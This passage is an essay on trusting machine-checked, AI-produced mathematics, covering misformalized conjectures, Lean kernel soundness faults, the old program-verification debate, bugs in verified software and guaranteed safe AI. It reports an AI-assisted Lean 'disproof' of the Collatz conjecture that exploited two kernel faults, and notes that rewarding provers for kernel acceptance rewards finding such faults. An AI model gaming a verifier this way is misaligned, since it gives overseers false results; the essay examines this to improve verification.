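*Formal Conjectures* served this purpose twice in 2026, in addition to its use for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps given by polynomials in several variables. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first.

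A counterexample is a certificate because one can check it directly, by calculating the determinant and then confirming, for example, that two different points go to the same place. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* describes this check as quick and straightforward once the example had been found. The formal proof in the *Formal Conjectures* repository therefore added little confidence in the calculation. Its main value was to confirm that the example refutes the conjecture as people had already written it.

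That matters because a small omission makes the conjecture easy to refute. In arithmetic modulo 3, the map that sends x to x − x³ has derivative 1 − 3x², which equals 1, but it sends 0, 1 and 2 all to 0. The real conjecture excludes such number systems. A formal statement without that exclusion would have a one-line counterexample of no interest.

Alpöge also announced a solution to the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere can be a complex manifold. A complex manifold is covered by patches with complex coordinates, and where patches overlap, their coordinates are related by complex-differentiable functions. Alpöge's answer was yes, and a repository by Alexeev contains a formal proof of the statement that was already in *Formal Conjectures*.

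Here the accuracy of the formal statement depends much more on the definition. Mathematicians have known since the 1940s that the six-dimensional sphere has an *almost* complex structure, a consistent way to multiply the directions at each point by the imaginary unit i. That structure doesn't have to come from complex coordinates. If the definition had left out the requirement about coordinates, the formal statement would have expressed this old theorem, and neither a prover nor a compiler would have detected the mistake.

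A formal statement can be wrong even if it was published before anyone tried to prove it, as the faulty versions of Erdős 728 and 1054 were. Its meaning can also change while its text stays the same, because a Mathlib update can change a definition that it uses. The maintainers therefore publish frozen snapshots, each tied to a particular version of Lean and Mathlib, and put corrections only into later snapshots.

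Adamczewski and Bloom explain that Epoch AI took the formal statements for 50 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős from *Formal Conjectures*. The remaining 17 problems had no formal statement there, so Epoch AI used an autoformalization system to write them. Bloom, who has spent years working out what Erdős meant, checked that each new statement faithfully represented the original problem. The models under test had to prove or disprove the statements and could not change them.

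### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It came with a four-page note and no paper, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes. The proof itself was 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could hope to read it soon, but Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis takes only a line or two. It covers every complex number s, with three conditions and a conclusion:

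| Part of the statement | Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | `riemannZeta s = 0` | The zeta function returns 0 at s |
| Second condition | `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on |
| Third condition | `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1 |
| Conclusion | `s.re = 1 / 2` | The real part of s is ½ |

The zeta function takes a complex number s and returns another. The hypothesis is that whenever it returns 0, the real part of s is ½, apart from the known "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Lean expression `-2 * (n + 1)` gives those zeros, since n starts at 0. In ordinary mathematics, the zeta function has no value at s = 1. In Lean, every function has a value everywhere, so the condition `s ≠ 1` keeps the arbitrary value there from affecting the hypothesis. Because `s.re` is a real number, Lean also treats `1 / 2` as a real number, so it means ½.

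The definition of `riemannZeta` remains to be checked. It entered Mathlib together with the statement of the hypothesis, through a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described more than a year before the proof. The same project added theorems that work as test lemmas, including, according to the paper, ζ(2) = π²/6 and Euler's formula for ζ(s) as a product over the primes. Euler's formula determines the function wherever the real part of s is greater than 1. Complex analysis then allows at most one differentiable extension to the rest of the plane, excluding s = 1. A reader who finds these properties in Mathlib can be confident that `riemannZeta` is the right function without studying how Mathlib constructs it.

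The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof a day after the release. It notes that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Someone could still have cheated by supplying an altered copy of Mathlib in which `RiemannHypothesis` meant something else. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ruled this out by comparing 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official ones.

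Sutherland's comparison covered four other theorems, including the analogous statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Sutherland labels this statement "GRH", for generalized Riemann hypothesis, but specifies that it covers only Dirichlet L-functions. Number theorists sometimes use the name for a claim about a much wider family, so a headline about "GRH" could easily overstate the theorem's scope.

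People were therefore sure what Alpöge had proved well before they understood why it was true. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes Sutherland as saying that much work remained to understand the mathematical details.

### Statements that arrive with the proof

The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable case, because it is famous and Mathlib already had the definitions. No one can write the formal statement of an unexpected theorem in advance. Anthropic reports that Claude, while working on the Riemann hypothesis, produced a different result about the zeta function and wrote the Lean formalization with Eric Easley, a staff member. Two Anthropic mathematicians separately studied what the result meant.

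The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was well known, but formalizing it involves more decisions. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes it for polynomials of degree d in n variables, where each variable is 0 or 1 and the polynomial's value is always between 0 and 1. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial has constant variance, some variable has influence at least 1/poly(d). A variable's influence is how much flipping it changes the polynomial's value on average.

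"Constant" and "poly" both contain implicit quantifiers. Written out, the conjecture is that for every v > 0 there is a number c such that, for all n, d and p, if p has variance at least v, then some variable has influence at least 1/(c·dᶜ). If a translator let c depend on p, the statement would be trivially true. Any polynomial with positive variance depends on at least one variable, so that variable has positive influence, and a large enough c would make the bound smaller than that influence.

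Another choice is whether to define influence as the average size of the change or as the average of its square. The change is never more than 1, so the average square is at most the average size, which is at most the square root of the average square. The choice is therefore harmless, because switching definitions only changes c. But a reviewer has to work this out, because the two formal statements look different.

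*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI), announced the proof together with a complete Lean formalization. PSI's research system found the proof, running a non-public Anthropic model. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), Jim Halverson checked the proof and the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean formalization. Four researchers who had earlier proved a special case were studying the work and preparing a shorter account. Since the formalization came from the same company as the proof, their reading provides part of the assurance that a statement fixed in advance provided for the Riemann hypothesis. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, has accepted that it is proved, which is good evidence that the theorem answers the question he and Ambainis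 meant.

A partial result needs its own formal statement. The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, for example, is a set of predictions in number theory, and a proof might cover only one case. A formal statement of the whole conjecture would then be the wrong target. Somebody has to state the case that the proof covers, and a reader has to check both that the Lean statement matches that case and that the case belongs to the conjecture.

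### From writing to reading

Contributors wrote the early statements in *Formal Conjectures* entirely by hand. Most recent submissions use AI tools, including coding assistants and autoformalization systems, for anything from help with syntax to a complete first draft. A person still reviews each submission, but people increasingly read existing statements rather than write them.

Writing a formal statement can expose problems that a reviewer might miss. Anyone who formalizes Green's problem 58 has to type a range for N, and may wonder whether small values are a problem. A reviewer may not question `N ≥ 1` because it looks normal. Several contributors discovered what was missing from Erdős 978 by trying to formalize it. If an AI tool fills such gaps with a plausible choice, as the judges in Feng and colleagues' experiment did, the reviewer may never learn that there was a choice.

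AI checks don't necessarily make up for this. Reviewers of *Formal Conjectures* use language models to compare statements with their sources, and the maintainers use Gemini and AlphaProof to look for errors. AlphaProof Nexus, which tries to solve the problems, relies on the same two systems. Suppose a model translating problems into formal statements misreads an unstated convention in 10% of them. If a judge whose mistakes are unrelated to the translator's catches 90% of those errors, 1% of the statements remain wrong. But if the same model is also the judge and always misreads the same conventions, all 10% remain wrong. Using models from different companies should help, but they were trained on many of the same books and may still share some errors.

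Errors in definitions are the most serious, because later statements inherit them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but warn against formalizing everything as quickly as possible. They write that doing this poorly would probably cause lasting damage. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to trust because people had spent years building and using the library it depends on. The same kernel would check a library that AI systems wrote in a few weeks, but people would not have spent years reading and using that library.

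Human review can still be independent if the reviewer knows the problem from somewhere other than the draft, as Bloom did when checking the statements for FrontierMath Erdős. In *Formal Conjectures*, an English version of each problem appears directly above the Lean. A reviewer who compares only those two will miss the error if an AI tool wrote both from the same misreading, so the reviewer has to go back to the paper or book in which the problem first appeared.

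## Does verification remove trust or move it?

However people review a formal statement, in the end somebody has to judge that it is right. It is therefore tempting to say that an automatic check only moves trust from the proof to the specification. Written out, the argument is:

1. An automatic check compares an output with a specification.
2. It does not test whether the specification expresses the intended problem.
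3. Nobody can fully formalize that relation, because one side of it is an informal intention.
4. So accepting a result rests on human judgement of the specification.

### The quarrel over program verification

The argument predates AI provers and comes from a dispute about program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification would fail, mainly for a social reason. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by explaining its proof to colleagues, restating it in their own terms and using it in other work, and that nobody would do this with a 20,000-line printout and the message "VERIFIED".

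De Millo and colleagues also objected on logical grounds. What people require of a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step between the two must be informal. They thought this, the third premise, was self-evident. Their article opens with a passage from the logician J. Barkley Rosser about a formal definition of logical correctness and the intuitive feeling it is supposed to match: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?"

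The journal printed letters in reply under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, beginning with praise from Pomerantz and Glazer (1979). In another letter, Joshua Turner of Penn Mutual Life supplied the first two premises, that a verifier needs the specification in machine-readable form and that it can therefore show only that two encodings agree. A third letter conceded this point in defending verification. A proof can establish that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification matches what users want. A verified program might still send somebody a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't rule that out.

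The philosopher James Fetzer restarted the dispute in 1988 with his article "Program Verification: The Very Idea". In the logician Jon Barwise's summary, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Fetzer argued that conclusive proofs are possible for abstract objects such as algorithms but not for physical ones. A running computer is a physical object, so knowledge of what it will do is uncertain, like all knowledge of the physical world. Fetzer later protested in an online discussion that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

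Fetzer describes a gap between the program and the machine, while the third premise concerns the gap between the specification and what people want. Fetzer's gap matters less for a theorem because a theorem doesn't have to run on a machine, although the program that checks its proof does.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a very short refutation of the claim that program verification is impossible. If a specification is always true, every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim as worded, but hardly what Fetzer meant. It also shows that the word "verified" guarantees little by itself, since a program can be verified against a specification that requires nothing.

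*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) applied the argument to mathematics. If someone presents computer files as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Pollack asks separately whether the files contain a valid derivation and whether the theorem they derive is Fermat's. A machine can answer the first question but not the second, because the second compares a formal statement with an informal one.

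### How far to trust the checker

The first premise assumes that the checker works. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`. The conjecture predicts that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

The disproof was invalid because it exploited the kernel fault that the Lean developers fixed on 28 July. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, excerpted by skybrian, they attribute the fault to a missing check on one kind of data-type definition. Three days after Kumar published the file, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows. The developers posted a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

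Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel lacked, but it had an unrelated fault, which its developers had fixed days earlier. The file exploited both flaws. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's fault.

More faults came to light that summer. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) list five soundness problems, including the Collatz one, and a sixth possible one. The notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026), released eleven days later, add several more. In general terms, these are some of the faults and what a second kernel would have done about them:

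| Fault | Effect on Lean's kernel | Would a second kernel have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on a data-type definition (Collatz) | Accepted a proof of False | Yes, if nanoda was up to date |
| Earlier comparisons could change the result of later ones | Accepted a proof of False | Yes, nanoda rejected the exploits |
| Faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | Accepted a proof of False | No, nanoda accepted it too |
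| Memory error in the software that runs the kernel | Could accept a proof of False | Yes, nanoda does not use that software |
| Errors in old versions of an arithmetic library | Could give wrong results in rare cases | Yes, if the second kernel did not use the library |

Lean4lean, a third kernel, had the Collatz fault because its developers copied that part of the official design. They probably avoided the fault in the third row, which nanoda shared. Separately written kernels are therefore useful but not fully independent.

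AI models found several of these faults. Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported others that the company's internal models had found. Strong models can find faults that users would not come across by chance in years, and rewarding a prover whenever the kernel accepts its output also rewards it for finding them.

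This undermines part of an older defence of verifiers. Critics had asked who would verify the verifier, and who would verify that one in turn. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) answered that a verifier is a single program, so people can justify putting a great deal of work into it. He also suggested having the verifier check proofs about itself, since its bugs were unlikely to make it wrongly accept a proof of its own correctness. This argument was reasonable for accidental errors, but it is weaker when a system searches for whatever the verifier will accept.

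McCarthy's first answer still holds. A kernel fault affects everyone who uses Lean, so many people have a reason to look for one. The Lean Kernel Arena publicly tests kernels on valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. If anyone can make a kernel accept a proof of False, something is clearly wrong, whereas recognizing a misformalization requires knowing what the mathematician meant.

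### What Comparator and SafeVerify leave to trust

Before Comparator compares a solution with the trusted challenge file, it builds both in a sandbox (a restricted environment meant to stop a program from interfering with the rest of the computer). According to its documentation, the result holds only under certain assumptions:

- The user controls or trusts the challenge file and everything it imports.
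- The user has not already compiled the solution, since a hostile file could have altered the challenge.
- The sandbox, the operating system and the hardware work.
- Lean's kernel is correct or, if the user also runs nanoda, at least one of the two kernels is.

The last assumption was false with the older nanoda, although it sounds very safe. Each kernel had a different fault, so neither was correct, and one file could exploit both. The Lean Language Reference confirms that Comparator alone did not protect against the Collatz fault. Comparator did protect against the fault Hulin found, which required a hostile program to run in the same process as the kernel.

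The first assumption covers the whole problem of faithfulness. *Comparator* can establish that the prover did not change the formal statement, but the statement may have been wrong from the start. The assumption also covers Mathlib. Users usually download a compiled copy to save time, which the documentation allows if they trust that nobody has changed its definitions.

Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes a similar tool, which also compares a submission with a target file and limits the axioms it can use. The tool does not check for certain keywords, some of which make Lean run different code from the definition. This does not affect theorems in pure mathematics, but someone who proves a theorem about a function and then runs it could be running code that the theorem does not cover.

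A person can also be misled when the kernel works correctly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The security company found the fault, in a function that cuts up text, while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. Pollack had pointed out the general danger in 1997. People read text on a screen while the kernel checks an internal structure, so they also have to trust the software that connects the two. Pollack thought discussions of small, trustworthy kernels often overlooked this.

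### What a proof reveals about its statement

The second premise is accurate about the kernel, which has no access to the intended problem. But a successful proof still provides some evidence about whether the statement is faithful. If the checker works, an accepted statement is true, which rules out every misformalization that is false.

The *Ground False* audit of ProofNet gives an idea of how much requiring a proof helps filter out unfaithful statements. Of 367 statements, 104 were false and another 100 were unfaithful but not false. A prover that proved every statement except the false ones would have 263 proofs, 100 of them for unfaithful statements. The share of unfaithful statements would fall from 56% to 38%.

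For open problems, however, a proof can be evidence that the formal statement was weakened, because weakened statements are much easier to prove. In the earlier example of 1,000 conjectures, they made up 3% of the collection but accounted for about 60% of the proofs. So a proof is reassuring if people expected the prover to be able to prove a faithful statement, and worrying if they did not.

### How much of the gap people can formalize

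The concept of area provides a good counterexample to the third premise. Barwise thought that in most applied mathematics nobody can prove that a model fits what it represents. He considered the Lebesgue integral, a standard way to define area, an exception because mathematicians have "something very close to a mathematical proof" that it matches the intuitive idea.

One argument for this starts with four things almost everyone believes about area. It is never negative, and a square with sides of length 1 has area 1. Moving a shape does not change its area. If somebody cuts a shape into a list of pieces, even an infinite list, the areas of the pieces add up to the area of the whole. Lebesgue's definition of area is provably the only one that has all these properties for a very wide class of shapes.

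Someone must still judge that area has these properties, but that is far easier than judging Lebesgue's definition directly. The test lemmas for Mathlib's zeta function likewise let readers check a definition through properties that are easier to judge.

This works when people agree on what a concept should do. It would not have helped with Erdős problem 741, where the question was whether Erdős meant natural, upper or lower density, all of which are precisely defined. More formalization makes the options clearer but does not show which one was intended.

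McCarthy gives the example of a computer that directs aircraft. Whether the program sends the right instructions is a mathematical question, but whether the planes land safely becomes one only with a mathematical theory of pilots and aeroplanes. Such a theory formalizes more of the intention and lets a proof cover safe landing, but somebody then has to judge whether the theory is accurate.

Pollack speculated in a footnote that the gap might one day close for mathematics. If everybody worked with accepted formal definitions, new conjectures would begin as formal statements, and nobody would have to ask whether a string of symbols was really Fermat's Last Theorem. This would remove translation errors. But people can misstate what they mean in any language, and somebody who thinks directly in Lean could still write `N ≥ 1` while meaning only large numbers.

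### Who has to judge, and what they have to trust

The premises show that accepting a result requires a judgement that the automatic check does not supply, but not that a human must make it, so the fourth line of the argument is slightly too strong. A language model can compare a formal statement with its source, and GPT-6 Astra's verdicts were right about 93% of the time in the test by Feng and colleagues. Somebody then has to decide whether to rely on the model, instead of judging the statement directly. When the statement is meant to capture a living person's intention, as with Ben Green's problem about functions on a group, that person has an authority that no other judge has.

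The word "moves" is also misleading. Someone who accepts an ordinary published theorem trusts that its proof is correct and that its statement means what it seems to mean. A formal check removes the need to trust the proof but adds a need to trust the checker and the translation into Lean. It doesn't change the question of whether the original problem was well posed.

Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on the error rates. Suppose 40% of an AI system's English proofs contain a fatal mistake, and 14% of formal statements are unfaithful, as in the audit of *Formal Conjectures*. If errors in the statements do not affect which proofs succeed, requiring a formal proof cuts the failure rate from 40% to 14%. But if experts have read an English proof and the chance of a fatal mistake is only 2%, a reader would be worse off relying on an unreviewed formal version instead, and should ask for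 both.

The parts of the trusted base differ in how many people depend on them and in how an error would show itself:

| Part | Who depends on it | How an error may show itself | What could replace or confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and operating system | Nearly everyone who uses a computer | Results differ between machines | A different machine |
| Kernel | Everyone who uses Lean | It accepts a proof of False | A separately written kernel |
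| Comparator and its sandbox | People who check untrusted proofs | An altered statement passes | SafeVerify, or a comparison by hand |
| A Mathlib definition | Everyone whose theorems use it | An expected theorem fails, or an absurd one has a proof | Another definition with a proof that they are equivalent |
| The formal statement | People who rely on this result | A surprisingly easy proof or disproof, or nothing at all | A second translation, which may share a misreading |
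| The intended problem | People who care about the question | Its author objects to the answer | Nothing |

The items in the lower rows have fewer users, and their faults have less obvious symptoms. A fault in the kernel would be far more damaging than one bad statement, because it could affect every theorem. But for any particular theorem, the figures suggest that an error is more likely to be in the statement. Careful audits found mistakes in 14% and 22% of formal statements that experts had already reviewed, whereas the release notes for the kernel faults describe exploits and mention no genuine theorem that turned out to be false.

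### A short statement and a long proof

Defenders of formal proof can reply that verification leaves far less to trust, even if some trust is still needed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, while Mathlib's statement of it has one or two. According to Pollack, a person has to read only the statement, any assumptions that the proof leaves open, and the definitions that the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions.

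This reply may fail for large software. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that the specifications of real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves, and that calculating the French national railway's payroll required more than 3,000 pay rates. The reply is much stronger for mathematics, because important theorems usually have short statements.

Even there, the number of lines is a poor measure. `riemannZeta` is one word, but its definition depends on other definitions, which depend on still others. Suppose a theorem depends on 200 definitions and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake that matters. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

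That calculation is too pessimistic for Mathlib, because thousands of theorems use the same basic definitions and a mistake in one would cause trouble elsewhere. It is more realistic for new definitions written for one conjecture. The number of little-used definitions is therefore a better measure of the remaining trust. By that measure, the Riemann hypothesis needs very little trust, while a conjecture with a page of new definitions may need a lot.

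Formal proof can also reduce this remaining trust. Once the kernel has checked that a definition has the properties people expect, a reader can rely on those properties and ignore the definition's details. Verification can therefore confirm a great deal about a specification, as long as people know which properties to check.

### Reading a proof also tests its theorem

Pollack's own reply is that ordinary mathematics has the same gap. Readers of a journal article have to work out what the theorem means, and this is no harder when the theorem is in a formal language they know. Mathematicians cannot prove that they have written what they meant, but nobody thinks published mathematics is worthless for that reason.

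This is right about the statement, but an ordinary reader usually reads the proof too. A reader who sees that the proof never uses compactness will wonder why the theorem mentions it. Another who tries the argument on an example may find that the example satisfies the hypotheses but not the conclusion.

De Millo and colleagues take a historical example from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. According to Euler's formula, a solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are its numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a square picture frame with mitred corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Mathematicians reformulated the theorem repeatedly over almost two hundred years before it became stable, working out what it should be by arguing about its proofs.

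Machine-written proofs lose much of this if nobody reads them. When OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026, people had understood almost none of the proofs, so almost nobody was testing the theorems in this way. The loss need not be permanent, since people may write shorter accounts later, as four researchers set out to do for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

De Millo and colleagues claimed that people must believe a formal verification blindly or not at all. Pollack rejected this, because different people can check the same proof with different programs and compare the results. Readers can also discuss a formal statement, and its precision gives them an advantage over readers of English. Two mathematicians can accept "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" for years without noticing that only one of them counts the empty set as compact. A Lean version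 of the statement would specify whether the empty set is included.

Leslie Lamport defended program verification in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*. In a later comment on the letter, he wrote that De Millo and colleagues had made some excellent observations but had framed the debate badly, as a choice between practical engineering without verification and an unrealistic faith in it. The same choice would be false in mathematics, because a machine can check each step of a proof while people study the ideas, and the two activities find different mistakes.

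### Errors that do not make a problem easy

A third reply is that users soon notice bad specifications. Richard Hill, one of the 1979 correspondents, thought they always did so very quickly, although he considered errors in specifications much more serious than ordinary bugs because neither testing nor proof can find them. His letter cites a survey of 69 organizations in which 60% of maintenance work went into enhancements, documentation and efficiency, and 17% into emergency fixes and routine debugging. This suggests that unsuitable specifications cause more maintenance work than bugs, although some of the enhancements must have been new requests rather than corrections of old mistakes.

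In formal mathematics, a suspiciously easy proof can signal that the formal statement is wrong, and the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* find many misformalizations this way.

But this warning appears only when the error makes the problem easy. The official Navier–Stokes problem omitted a condition on pressure, which made statement D much harder than intended. No easy proof existed to expose the loophole, and it remained for about eleven years before Tao described it, even though the problem was famous.

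The warning also fails when the wrong statement is still difficult to prove. An AI system could spend days proving a theorem about natural density when the question was about lower density, and the effort would look like success. People who expected a hard proof and received one would have no reason to recheck the statement. A long proof doesn't show that the theorem is hard, either, because a prover may write thousands of lines for something that has a clever half-page argument.

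Theorems also have fewer users than billing software, and those users rely on them less often. If a formal theorem is too weak, someone who needs the missing part will notice when their next proof fails. For a basic lemma, that may happen within a week. A solution to an isolated problem may have no users, so the error can last until someone rereads the statement.

### Whether "unchecked" is the right word

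The organizers of Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization say that new problems "will be carefully reviewed", while Comparator automatically verifies the solutions. Calling the step from the intended problem to the specification "unchecked", as people sometimes do, would hide this review.

Often several people examine a result. Lean had already accepted Logical Intelligence's proof of a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős, but the company's chief science officer, the Fields medallist Mike Freedman, still emailed Kevin Buzzard to ask for his opinion. According to the first-person account quoted by skybrian, Buzzard and a postdoctoral researcher, Thomas Browning, both examined the result.

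Review and machine checking are nevertheless different kinds of evidence. Anyone can rerun a kernel on the same file and should get the same result, but a second reviewer may reach a different verdict, as happened with 56 of the 300 statements in *Fyan*. Reviewers also get tired, may not know the relevant convention, and cannot easily show which possibilities they considered. Calling a statement "verified" because an expert has read it would therefore overstate the evidence as much as calling it "unchecked" would understate it.

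The Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib and the statements that Bloom compared with Erdős's problems have been reviewed but not machine-checked. Many of the Lean files that OpenAI released in October could still fairly be called unchecked a month later, because nobody had systematically compared their theorems with the papers. The phrase "verified in Lean" applies equally to all of them. It would be more useful to add who compared the statement with the intended problem, which source they used, and whether they did so before or after seeing the proof.

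## Specifications for software and for AI safety claims

AI systems now do some alignment research, which is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. One proposal is to accept their results whenever people can check them, without trusting the systems that produced them. This reasoning is sound for proofs, because a proof that the kernel accepts is equally good whether it comes from a Fields medallist or from a model that its developers suspect of sabotage. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares finding such a proof to looking for a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than confirming that something is a needle.

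A proof establishes only the properties written in its specification, while a safety claim is about a system running in the world. The closest precedent is verified software, where researchers have looked for the bugs that remain after a proof.

### Bugs that survived verification

CompCert is a compiler that translates C source code into machine instructions. Its developers formally proved much of the translation correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it and ten other C compilers with a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. The outputs should all match, so if one differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two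 widely used compilers.

Researchers found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in an unverified part of the compiler. One involved the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`. In C, `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so the comparison should evaluate to 1. CompCert's code returned 0, presumably because it treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for a 16-bit number, from −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert generated it with −44,432. The formal description set no limit on the number, so the proof was correct for the processor as described, but not for the real one. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught the mistake.

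Yang and colleagues also used about six years of processor time to look for wrong code from CompCert's middle stages. They found none, although they had found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested. The random programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the tests don't cover those features, but the result is still strong evidence that the proof prevented such bugs.

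A later study looked at distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when machines crash or messages go astray. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months on three verified systems. They read the code, wrote test cases, and ran the systems while a tool duplicated and reordered network messages and caused disk errors. They found 16 bugs:

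| System | Code connecting the verified part to network and disk | Specification | Verification tools | Verified protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 11 bugs in the first column came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's servers, for example, relied on the network to deliver every message exactly once, but they used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could therefore overwrite a newer one. One of Verdi's crashes happened when code generated from a verified function ran out of memory after another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's return value but not its memory use.

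IronFleet's specification bug is closer to the misformalizations in mathematics. A computer that gets no reply will send its request again, and the server should carry out the request only once. Otherwise a request to add 1 to a counter might add 2. IronFleet handled this correctly, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that linearizability, the property they set out to prove, did not require this protection as they understood it. So specialists understood a standard term in their field differently, much as "density" in Erdős's problems can be read in several ways.

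Chapar's specification had a simpler bug. One test checked that a message was not empty, but it ran only if the message was "Uploaded", so it could never fail.

The protocols are the hardest part of such systems to get right, and they have many bugs in unverified systems. Finding no protocol bugs in three verified systems is impressive, although the systems were research prototypes and the researchers may have missed some. In both studies, the proofs seem to have worked where they applied, and the bugs were in unverified code, the tools, the specification or the description of the environment. A theorem about prime numbers has no environment to describe, so mathematicians avoid the kind of error that was most common in the distributed systems.

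The seven-line change also suggests a way to test specifications. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that automatically disables parts of a program and checks whether the result still verifies. If it does, either the disabled part was unnecessary or the specification is incomplete. An evaluator can be tested the same way, by giving it deliberately broken candidates and seeing which ones it accepts.

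### World models and safety specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to come with guarantees of this kind. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

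The world model is necessary because the same output can be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another. Without a world model, people can specify only which outputs should follow which inputs. The model also has to include the kind of assumption that failed in Chapar and Verdi, but covering whatever the AI system can affect, not just networks and disks.

A safety guarantee can account for uncertainty in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε. If the verifier proves that a system is safe for n steps in the model, the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 1 in 10,000, this bound is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000 steps. A useful guarantee for a system that runs for years would need a model with a far smaller ε.

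Some safety specifications are easy to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, checking the specification only requires comparing strings of letters. They also describe a more ambitious version that rejects any sequence people could use to produce something harmful, which requires a model of how molecules cause disease.

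One objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply, because assumptions are easier to challenge once they are written down. They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, which would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because the AI system's accurate model might be unreadable, and the proposal works best with a model that people can audit.

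They concede that a model of human behaviour may not be able to be both readable and accurate. They would therefore allow for a range of things each person might do and require the system to be safe in every case. This can reject good solutions, as the conservative evaluators for the moving sofa can. For instance, if the model allows a user to draw any conclusion from any message, then no message is provably free of deception.

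*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this research among its priorities but states that the necessary models "remain challenging to construct".

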